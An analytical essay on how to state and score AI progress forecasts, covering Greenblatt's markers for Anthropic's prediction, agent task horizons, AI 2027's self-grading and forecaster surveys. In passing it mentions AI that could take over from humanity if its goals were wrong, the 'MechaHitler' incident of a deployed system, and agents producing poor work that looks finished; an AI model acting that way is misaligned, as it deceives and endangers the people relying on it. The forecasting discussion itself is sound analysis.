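In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

The definition doesn't specify a required success rate, so a forecast that used it would be hard to score. OpenAI's agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, a month after the announcement. Extending the October curve to 24 hours of work gives a success rate of about 17%. This is a long extrapolation, but it shows that a system can handle some tasks that take a few days and still fail at most of them.

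The phrase "under human direction" is also an important qualification. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim. But the need for help does distinguish an intern from an Automated Coder, which a company would have to value above its whole engineering staff.

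The intervention figure is hard to interpret as a measure of ability because some agents would have failed without help, while others might have succeeded if the researcher had waited. It is a better measure of how much human attention the work still takes, and that attention is a bottleneck even when the agent is capable.

In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer assisted by a 2024 model, according to Infobae. The poll compares the model directly with a person, but the choice was hypothetical and the group was small. A model can also be more useful than an engineer without being able to replace one, because it is always available and a researcher can run many copies at once.

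### Unpublished research questions

Most of the tasks in OpenAI's records are pieces of a project that a person has already planned. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) tested whether agents could take on a project's central question. They thought existing evaluations were either too narrow or relied on blind peer review, which is overstretched and inconsistent.

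In the "shadow evaluations" run by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent gets the main research question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't have seen the answer in its training data. The paper's authors then grade the result. The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power.

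The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. The original authors rejected both results. The agents worked alone and had plenty of time, so slow adoption and busy human colleagues can't explain the failure. This result bears more directly on capability than the other evidence from real work.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders are not neutral, since a researcher who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The result also fits the benchmark trend better than it first appears to. A conference paper usually takes a team months, so a model with a horizon of days would probably fail at one. A better test of whether judgement lags behind engineering would use open-ended questions that take people only a day or two.

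METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues moves in that direction by including tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was glad to see more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them, but thought a fuller understanding would require much more work. The results are consistent with Epoch AI's tests on its own office work.

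### More agent work and the pace of progress

Figures on how much people use AI are the least informative about what it can do. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Both figures measure adoption, and would rise if the agents improved, but also if researchers learned to run more of them at once or cared less about wasting computing power.

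The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI cautioned that its computing power had grown significantly, so the agents may not be the main cause. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

OpenAI's models have improved only slightly faster than the general trend. iXBT reports that the company's leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. The two versions of the index may not be strictly comparable. Most of the period also came before the surge in agent use, and research done in October may not affect a released model for months. The figures are therefore compatible with agents having either a small effect or a large one that has yet to appear.

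Human judgement is one possible bottleneck. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the main ideas to people.

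Staff also complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that looked finished. TechRadar notes that such work can need substantial correction. When a task has an automatic scorer, a program checks the output, but at work a person has to check it, which takes longer with more agents even if each agent's success rate stays the same.

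## Testing a forecast that comes without numbers

OpenAI's records of agent work at least give forecasters something to count, but the heads of AI companies often forecast without any measure. Someone then has to decide what the forecast means before anyone can check it. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, did this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. He chose Anthropic because, as far as he knew, no other AI company had an official date.

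### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic describes powerful AI mostly in words, saying its abilities should match or exceed those "of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* adds that it can do anything a person can do from a computer, including directing experiments and ordering materials, and can work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. The only figures are for the number of copies, in the millions, and the speed of each, roughly 10 to 100 times that of a human. An observer could check the speed, but no test shows when a system has become better than a Nobel Prize winner at proving theorems and writing novels.

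The company's confidence is also unclear, because its wording changed from one document to the next.

| When | Where | Claim about powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the US government | Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post about the submission | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |
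| January 2026 | Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | Could arrive within one to two years |

The blog post gives the firmest version of the prediction and attributes it to Amodei's essay, which made a weaker claim. The submission also said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied a probability of perhaps 80% by then.

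*Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the January 2026 wording, which allows a later date and is less firm. Its window of one to two years runs to January 2028. If powerful AI arrived in November 2027, Amodei could fairly claim that his 2026 essay was right, though the 2025 blog post would have been wrong.

### Greenblatt's criteria

Greenblatt replaced the comparison with Nobel Prize winners with three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to take over:

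- all or virtually all AI research and development, at least as fast as people would do it
- virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

These criteria concern what AI is able to do, so it could meet them without taking over every laboratory at once. There might not be enough computing power for that, and a company could keep the system secret. But Greenblatt expected there to be enough copies to do a substantial part of America's remote office work, perhaps more than a quarter, if companies used them for that and regulators allowed it.

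Greenblatt read "early 2027" as the first third of the year, then extended it to the first half to be charitable. He would consider the prediction clearly wrong if AI obviously met none of the three criteria by the start of July 2027. The result could still be disputed if AI met one criterion and failed the other two. He regarded automated AI research as the minimum that Anthropic had predicted, and thought employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily.

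Anthropic gave no probability, so he had to infer one. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" suggests closer to 25%. He settled on about 50% for Anthropic's forecast and gave his own probability as 6%.

Even with these numbers, a miss in July 2027 would be weak evidence of who understood AI better. The chance of a miss is 50% on Anthropic's view and 94% on Greenblatt's, which is less than twice as high. An arrival on time would be much stronger evidence, since it is about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view (50% against 6%). Waiting until the deadline would also leave no time to prepare if Anthropic was right. Greenblatt therefore looked for earlier events on which the two views differed.

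### Markers worked backwards from March 2027

Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the period before powerful AI, so Greenblatt built a timeline leading to powerful AI in March 2027. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches a comparable level of ability in September 2027. In October 2025, he thought real progress was about four months behind the scenario, at the level it gave for June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to go from that level to the one in September 2027, but Anthropic's prediction left only 17, so he compressed the scenario to about 60% of its length (17 ÷ 27 is 0.63).

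| Date | Research engineers work | AI usually completes engineering tasks of |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | |
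| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |

The tasks arise inside an AI company, and the times are how long a competent engineer without special knowledge of the task would take. "Usually" means more than half the time.

For the prediction in the table to come true, task length would have to grow from eight working hours in March 2026 to 80 in June, or 3.3 doublings in three months. METR's fastest estimate was one doubling in about three months. Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 roughly matched the table's March row.

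He considered several reasons why progress might be faster than the trend: AI might speed up AI research, companies might find a much better way to use reinforcement learning, or someone might make a breakthrough. He thought AI would speed up research greatly only at a higher level of ability, and that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happened roughly once a decade. He had more sympathy for a simpler argument. AI systems had gone from barely doing multi-step software engineering to being fairly good at it in 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough to automate it. This made him less certain about the trend. But even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he considered powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not, because getting from one to the other could take one to four years.

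Greenblatt chose the markers and Anthropic never adopted them, so if AI missed them all, the company could reply that it had expected a different path, such as a sudden jump in early 2027. Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress because he knew of no sign that the company was counting on a jump. He also assumed larger productivity gains than he himself expected, because Anthropic's view seemed to require them.

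### What had happened by December 2026

AI progressed faster on METR's tasks than Greenblatt had expected. He extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by May, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours.

Tasks inside a company are harder than METR's, so Greenblatt halved METR's horizons to compare them with his markers. Halving Mythos Preview's 16 hours gives one working day, the level he had set for March. By September, however, the path required AI to complete tasks many months long. METR's November update reportedly gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week, or 20 hours after the same conversion. That is two doublings short of even the June marker, or about seven months of progress at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

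OpenAI's records of its own work suggest a larger shortfall. In October its agents completed only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so they had not clearly reached the March marker. There are problems with how OpenAI samples and times this work, but they could not plausibly account for the difference between a few hours and many months.

One of his markers came early. On his path, AI would be able to complete enormous new software projects with easily checked results around October or November 2026, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in C with similar performance. In spring 2026, he reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. AI agents running in software he had built had also done what looked like three to 12 months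 of useful work on each of two large projects, although the code quality was low.

He had expected AI's horizon on such projects to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks, but he now put it at about 20 times, and possibly more than 100. He thought this was because an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its program until it passes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Most AI research doesn't work this way, because experiments are expensive and choosing good ones takes judgement. He therefore considered this marker's early arrival weaker evidence for the rest of the path than he would have in 2025.

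#### The speed-up of engineers

The markers for engineers' speed are harder to check because the answer depends on what the speed-up means. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a fourfold productivity gain from a staff survey. Taken literally, that figure would have put the company past the June marker two months early. Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold gain was very unlikely. He estimated about 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x for all technical work.

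His figures are for serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster everyone would have to work to match the value of the AI. Employees answering a survey may instead estimate how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. That estimate is usually higher, because people with AI do many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. He also said he would rather have the views of a few employees who understood how these measures differ than an unbiased sample of all staff.

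By October, Anthropic's employees were reporting a gain of about 12 times, more than double the September marker, in informal polls that METR treated as very weak evidence. A less direct check starts from the company's rate of progress. In Greenblatt's April model, the pace of AI research is

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is how many times faster people work and *C* is the growth in computing power for experiments. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs. With *C* unchanged, a true fourfold gain makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

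The model can also be used to calculate the gain in people's speed from the rate of progress. After METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Research would have to be about 2.05 times as fast to produce that rate. The corresponding gain in people's speed depends on the exponent of *L*, for which Greenblatt considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible.

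| Exponent of *L* | Gain in speed needed for 1.7 times the progress |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 times |
| 0.55 | 3.7 times |
| 0.3 | 10.9 times |

The September marker of 5 falls inside this range, so METR's estimate can't show whether Anthropic reached it. The marker also covers only engineers, who probably gained somewhat more than technical staff as a whole. In his 2025 post, Greenblatt guessed that making engineers ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster. If that guess and the estimate of 1.7 are both right, Anthropic's engineers were well ahead of the marker.

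The speed-up may therefore have been roughly on the path to powerful AI, while AI's ability to work alone was far behind it. In Greenblatt's path, the two rise together. But METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is far short of the December marker, at which AI does virtually all research engineering.

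#### How the two sides should respond

Greenblatt had written down in advance how he would change his forecast under different outcomes. If the June markers came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15% and move his median to the start of 2031. If progress beat his expectations but fell short of the path, he would move his dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

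The evidence up to December fits the second case better, at least for AI's ability to work alone. In his spring revision, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His median date was early 2031 for a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

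He also asked people who make such predictions to admit when they turn out wrong. Between March 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic and its chief executive changed "we expect" to "could" and moved the date back a year. That is a reasonable revision, but readers can't easily recognize it as one unless the new statement mentions the old one.

### The forecast about 90% of code

Amodei also made a numerical prediction in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. In November 2025, after the six-month deadline had passed, Greenblatt believed the 90% prediction had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

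The forecast is hard to test partly because Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Suppose a company's engineers add 1,000 lines a day to its products, of which AI writes 60%. They also use 3,000 lines a day in scripts that they run once and delete, of which AI writes 99%. AI's share is 60% if only product code counts and 89% if the scripts count too. One company's share may also be very different from the share worldwide.

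The larger problem is that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work gets done. Engineers who spend a fifth of their time typing code could see very different gains when AI writes 90% of the code. If AI takes over 90% of their typing and they do everything else as before, they work only 1.22 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). If they spend the time they save checking the AI's code, they work no faster. If they write as much code as before and AI adds nine times as much equally useful code, output rises tenfold.

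Real figures from that period were close to the low end of this range. Greenblatt cites results from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation, in which Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster. He thought AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept, and a larger share of single-use scripts. A forecaster who treated 90% as nearly full automation would have badly misjudged how close full automation was.

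A forecast therefore isn't informative just because it includes a number. The code forecast is easier to score than the forecast about powerful AI, but even with a correct score, people would have learned little about when AI would surpass them.

At Davos in January 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei repeated a broader prediction that AI would replace the work of software engineers within a year. The prediction may well be right if "the work" means typing code. If it means everything an engineer does, the natural test is whether an Automated Coder exists by January 2027. That is very unlikely, given that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

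### Hassabis's moving dates

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives dates for AGI in interviews. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* collects three of them.

| When he spoke | What he said | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years away | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
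| Later in 2026 | Two to three years away | 2028 or 2029 |

Within a year, the early end of his range moved about two years earlier and the late end about six years earlier, narrowing the range from five years to one or two. He attached no probability to either range, so readers can't tell how his confidence changed. If both were 80% intervals, he became much more confident, and the second range would leave only about a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2029. If they were only rough guesses about the most likely years, he may be much less certain than that.

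Forecasters are right to take the progress of 2026 into account when they revise their dates. But Hassabis described himself as "updating nearer and nearer", and a run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier ones may have been too small. Someone who expects to move a date earlier again next year should generally move it now. Greenblatt points out an exception in his own case. He expected to move his dates slightly later in a typical year, to balance a small chance of moving them much earlier. Three interviews are too few to show whether Hassabis reacts too slowly, but a record with probabilities would eventually show it.

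Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That is a legitimate reason, but it makes his dates harder to treat as his best estimates.

Hassabis's comments do contain material for a test. In an April interview, he said AI still couldn't learn continuously from experience, keep track of information over long periods, or reason without basic mistakes. A forecaster could turn the first of these into a marker such as "by the end of 2027, a publicly available system can learn a company's procedures from a month of work and still follow them six months later, without anyone retraining it or giving it written notes". If AGI is due in 2028 or 2029 and requires continuous learning, a system like this should appear first. But companies might get around the problem by giving systems better notes, and then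 a missed marker wouldn't show that AGI was far away. Hassabis could say in advance whether that workaround would count.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes its November 2026 claim that it was "making strong progress". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had introduced the date as one of the company's internal goals and warned that it might be quite wrong. A company may set a goal it has only a 20% chance of reaching because the goal motivates people. Anyone who wants to use March 2028 as a forecast should therefore first ask OpenAI how likely it thinks success is.

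### Scoring "AGI 2027"

"AGI 2027", from the State of AI Report 2026, is shorter than any of these forecasts, with only a term and a year. Greenblatt could work from several paragraphs about powerful AI, but anyone grading this forecast would have to choose a definition of AGI, and that choice alone could decide the grade.

| Possible meaning of AGI | Evidence about 2027 |
|---|---|
| As good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | In an October 2026 poll, 22.3% of the researchers said it already existed |
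| As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| A system that passes all of Metaculus's harder tests | Users' median in July 2026 was October 2032 |

A grader using the loosest meaning could mark the prediction correct even if nothing new happened in 2027. The strictest meaning in the table might not be met even after a year of very fast progress, because one of its tests requires a robot to assemble a model car.

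The review grades its own predictions each year, which most forecasters don't do. It counted its 2025 prediction about purchases by AI agents as a miss when it could not confirm the figures. "AGI 2027" contains no figures that would require the graders to count it as a miss, and the graders belong to the same publication that made the prediction.

One more sentence would have prevented this, such as "We will count this as correct if Metaculus resolves its question on the first general AI system by December 31, 2027." Readers could object to the test, but they would know what the prediction was.

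### Whether a forecast needs a measure

Forecasts without measures can let people avoid being proved wrong. Forecasters can later choose a favourable meaning for a vague phrase, such as "the work" of software engineers, or stop repeating a prediction without withdrawing it. Sceptics can do the same. A prediction that AGI will neither exist nor be "imminent" on January 1, 2030 has a clear date, but its outcome would be hard to judge, because people already disagree about whether AGI exists and would disagree even more about whether it is near.

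Vague forecasts can also hide disagreement. Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that the only people he knew of at Anthropic who expected powerful AI as early as the company's official date were Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder. He thought many employees expected it only somewhat later. A single company statement hides that range. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, and two people who both predict "AGI soon" may disagree about all three.

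The main counterargument, from Toby Ord, is that the most precise event may not be the one that matters. He compares AGI to a cloud, which has a clear enough shape from a distance but not from close up. He wants to know how long people have to prepare, for instance by making AI safe or agreeing to pause it. AI would have crossed his threshold of dramatic change if it had, for example, made half of all people permanently unemployable, doubled the world's rate of technological progress, or become able to take over from humanity if its goals were wrong.

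The reader who objected to this threshold also pointed out that the examples differ greatly and that each is vague in its own way. Nobody can directly observe whether AI *could* take over, and it is hard to distinguish the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed. Ord accepted this, but knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. Anyone who forecasts a precise event instead must also forecast how that event relates to what matters.

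Sarma and colleagues support part of his position. They recommend using AGI forecasts mainly to build scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. A planner can use the description of a "country of geniuses" to work out what to prepare for, even without a test for when it has arrived.

Ord's argument is good against forecasting *only* what is easy to measure, and the forecast about code is an example of what can go wrong. But nothing stops a forecaster from publishing both forecasts. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will do virtually all AI research by the end of 2028. If it does, she gives a 50% chance of dramatic changes to civilization by 2030, and otherwise 5%. Her overall probability is

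0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23.

The 23% refers to Ord's kind of event and is as vague as before. The 40% is much easier to check, and at the end of 2028 her forecast for 2030 should become either about 50% or about 5%, depending on the result. If she instead says that AI research was never important, everyone can see that she has changed her mind. Someone who agrees with the 40% but not with the 50% can also say exactly where they disagree with her.

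Planning requires observable events too. In the same recommendations, Sarma and colleagues call for explicit triggers, fixed in advance, for governments to reconsider their plans. They also prefer several imperfect indicators to one definitive measure. Greenblatt's markers show why. Software projects with easily checked results arrived early, AI's ability to complete ordinary tasks alone came late, and the speed-up of engineers is still disputed. A forecaster who had watched only one of these markers would have reached a different conclusion about powerful AI depending on which one it was.

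Even when a criterion is precise, someone must be able to see whether AI has met it. Greenblatt thought the public would learn of powerful AI fairly soon, because he expected companies to release it or something close to it. But the criterion he considered easiest to judge, the automation of AI research, is easy mainly for people who work at AI companies. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track this automation in a standard format that they could share if necessary. They doubt that any company will go first, because the figures could help competitors and attract regulators. If Anthropic has an unreleased system in July 2027 that does virtually all of the company's research, outsiders may need the kind of access METR had in 2026 to score Anthropic's prediction.

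## Scoring forecasts after the fact

Even if outsiders get enough access in July 2027 to establish whether powerful AI exists, they will still need a rule for judging the forecasters by that result. The 50% that Greenblatt inferred for Anthropic and his own 6% can serve as an example.

### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it.

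| Outcome | Brier score for 50% | Brier score for 6% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event doesn't happen | 0.25 | 0.0036 | 0.94 ÷ 0.50, about 1.9 to 1 for the 6% forecaster |
| The event happens | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 ÷ 0.06, about 8 to 1 for the 50% forecaster |

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 6% can expect an average score of 0.056 by saying so, while saying 50% guarantees a worse score of 0.25.

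If one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and a second gives it 6%, their Brier scores will be 0.25 and 0.0036 if the event doesn't happen (lower is better). Despite the large gap in scores, this outcome is only weak evidence that the second forecaster is more credible. A reader who found the two equally credible beforehand should now favour the second by about 65 to 35. If the event happens, the same reader should favour the first by about 89 to 11.

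Asking more questions makes it easier to tell which forecaster is better, because the likelihood ratios from independent questions multiply. If five such questions each favour the same forecaster by 1.9 to 1, together they favour her by more than 20 to 1. Questions about AI are rarely independent, though, since one burst of fast progress can raise several benchmark scores at once. Interim questions also resolve while there is still time to act on the answers. One has already counted against Greenblatt, since, as Mowshowitz pointed out, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was well above what Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

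The likelihood ratio can also compare forecasts of dates if forecasters publish a full distribution. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland's median arrival date was January 2030. If none exists by April 2030, and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, the ratio will favour Lifland's August forecast over Kokotajlo's by almost 5 to 1.

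### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027* is a story with figures for specific dates, so it has few probabilities to score. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead scores each numerical prediction by how fast the world was progressing relative to the story. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
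|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The group had a sensible reason for using the method that gives the lowest figure, since what AI can do with a given amount of computing power is much less certain than how much computing power there will be.

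The group then used this pace to adjust the rest of the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some of the grades depend on faults in the measures. The time horizon was on schedule compared with the group's model, but at only 0.66 of the pace shown in the graph the group published by mistake. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified limit scores to roughly 84%, slightly below the predicted 85%. That limit would have made the predicted score hard to reach at any date, though it doesn't explain why the best model was still at 74.5% in mid-2025.

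The worst grade, 17%, was for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this was mostly because the group had changed its mind about the starting point. To take hypothetical numbers, suppose the scenario predicted that the speed-up would rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and the group now thinks it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. That rise of 0.2 is two-thirds of the predicted 0.3. But measured from the old starting point of 1.2, the rise is only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

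#### The later revisions

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Faster progress may have caused the increase, but so may the group's decision to drop some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which contained a large miss on SWE-bench Verified. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

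The largest miss in August was on public attention. AI seemed far more prominent than a year earlier, but the survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no change. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure.

In August, AI's effect on research still received one of the lowest grades. Three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. The change came more from better evidence about one company than from the passage of time, and further evidence could change the result again.

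#### Predictions that nobody could grade

The group judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, but several were too vague to test. One was that companies would update their models "frequently". A reader who took this to mean daily or weekly updates gave it a B or B-minus. Another was that AI systems in real use would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The group wasn't sure whether to count the "MechaHitler" incident, because users had partly provoked it and a footnote excluded behaviour that users encouraged.

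Other predictions were precise, but outsiders couldn't check them. Companies reveal so little about training that the group couldn't rule out a much larger training run than any it knew of. It stopped grading the prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it lacked data. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" (reliably has the goals its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

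All these forecasters graded their own predictions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare influential models with outcomes as evidence accumulates. An outside grader might have used the same data but would have had less reason to be lenient on the vague predictions.

### A survey with a year to run

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of an AI Digest forecasting survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

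| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
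| Americans who consider technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected more than three times as much public concern as there was, and predicted only about half the actual revenue. The survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old, but that explains only part of the gap, because even tripling the actual figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have given only $19.2 billion.

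Some of the survey's other questions can be scored with the Brier score. Forecasters gave the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of several areas during the year. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much. A fourth, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

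### Todd's comparison

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. He suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

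Much of his evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. The table gives his figures, not the institute's own report of its results. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
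| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

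Some of these questions don't formally close until the end of December, but the forecasters have already clearly underestimated progress on the benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI reached more than twice Todd's forecast a year early. The FrontierMath result is harder to compare with his forecast because Epoch corrected many of the problems in June 2026, after he had made it. Still, the score had passed his 32% before the corrections.

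The largest error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. Many people consider the question settled, but forecasters may have to wait to score it because formal validation could take several years.

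Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points, when on an S-curve it is closer to a doubling. An equivalent gain from 10% would bring the score to almost 20%, not 12%.

The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals, and the other two forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. His record is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, and the size of the two misses is more informative than their number.

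### Who chooses the forecasts to score

The institute wrote the panel's questions before anyone knew the answers, so Todd's comparison avoids the worst kind of selection bias. He also reports his own failures and includes a subject that most forecasters got right. They expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has not had one.

The mix of questions still favours his conclusion. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problem all involve work with checkable answers, the area in which AI improved fastest, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Scores on new benchmarks also start low, which leaves far more room for a forecast to be too low than too high.

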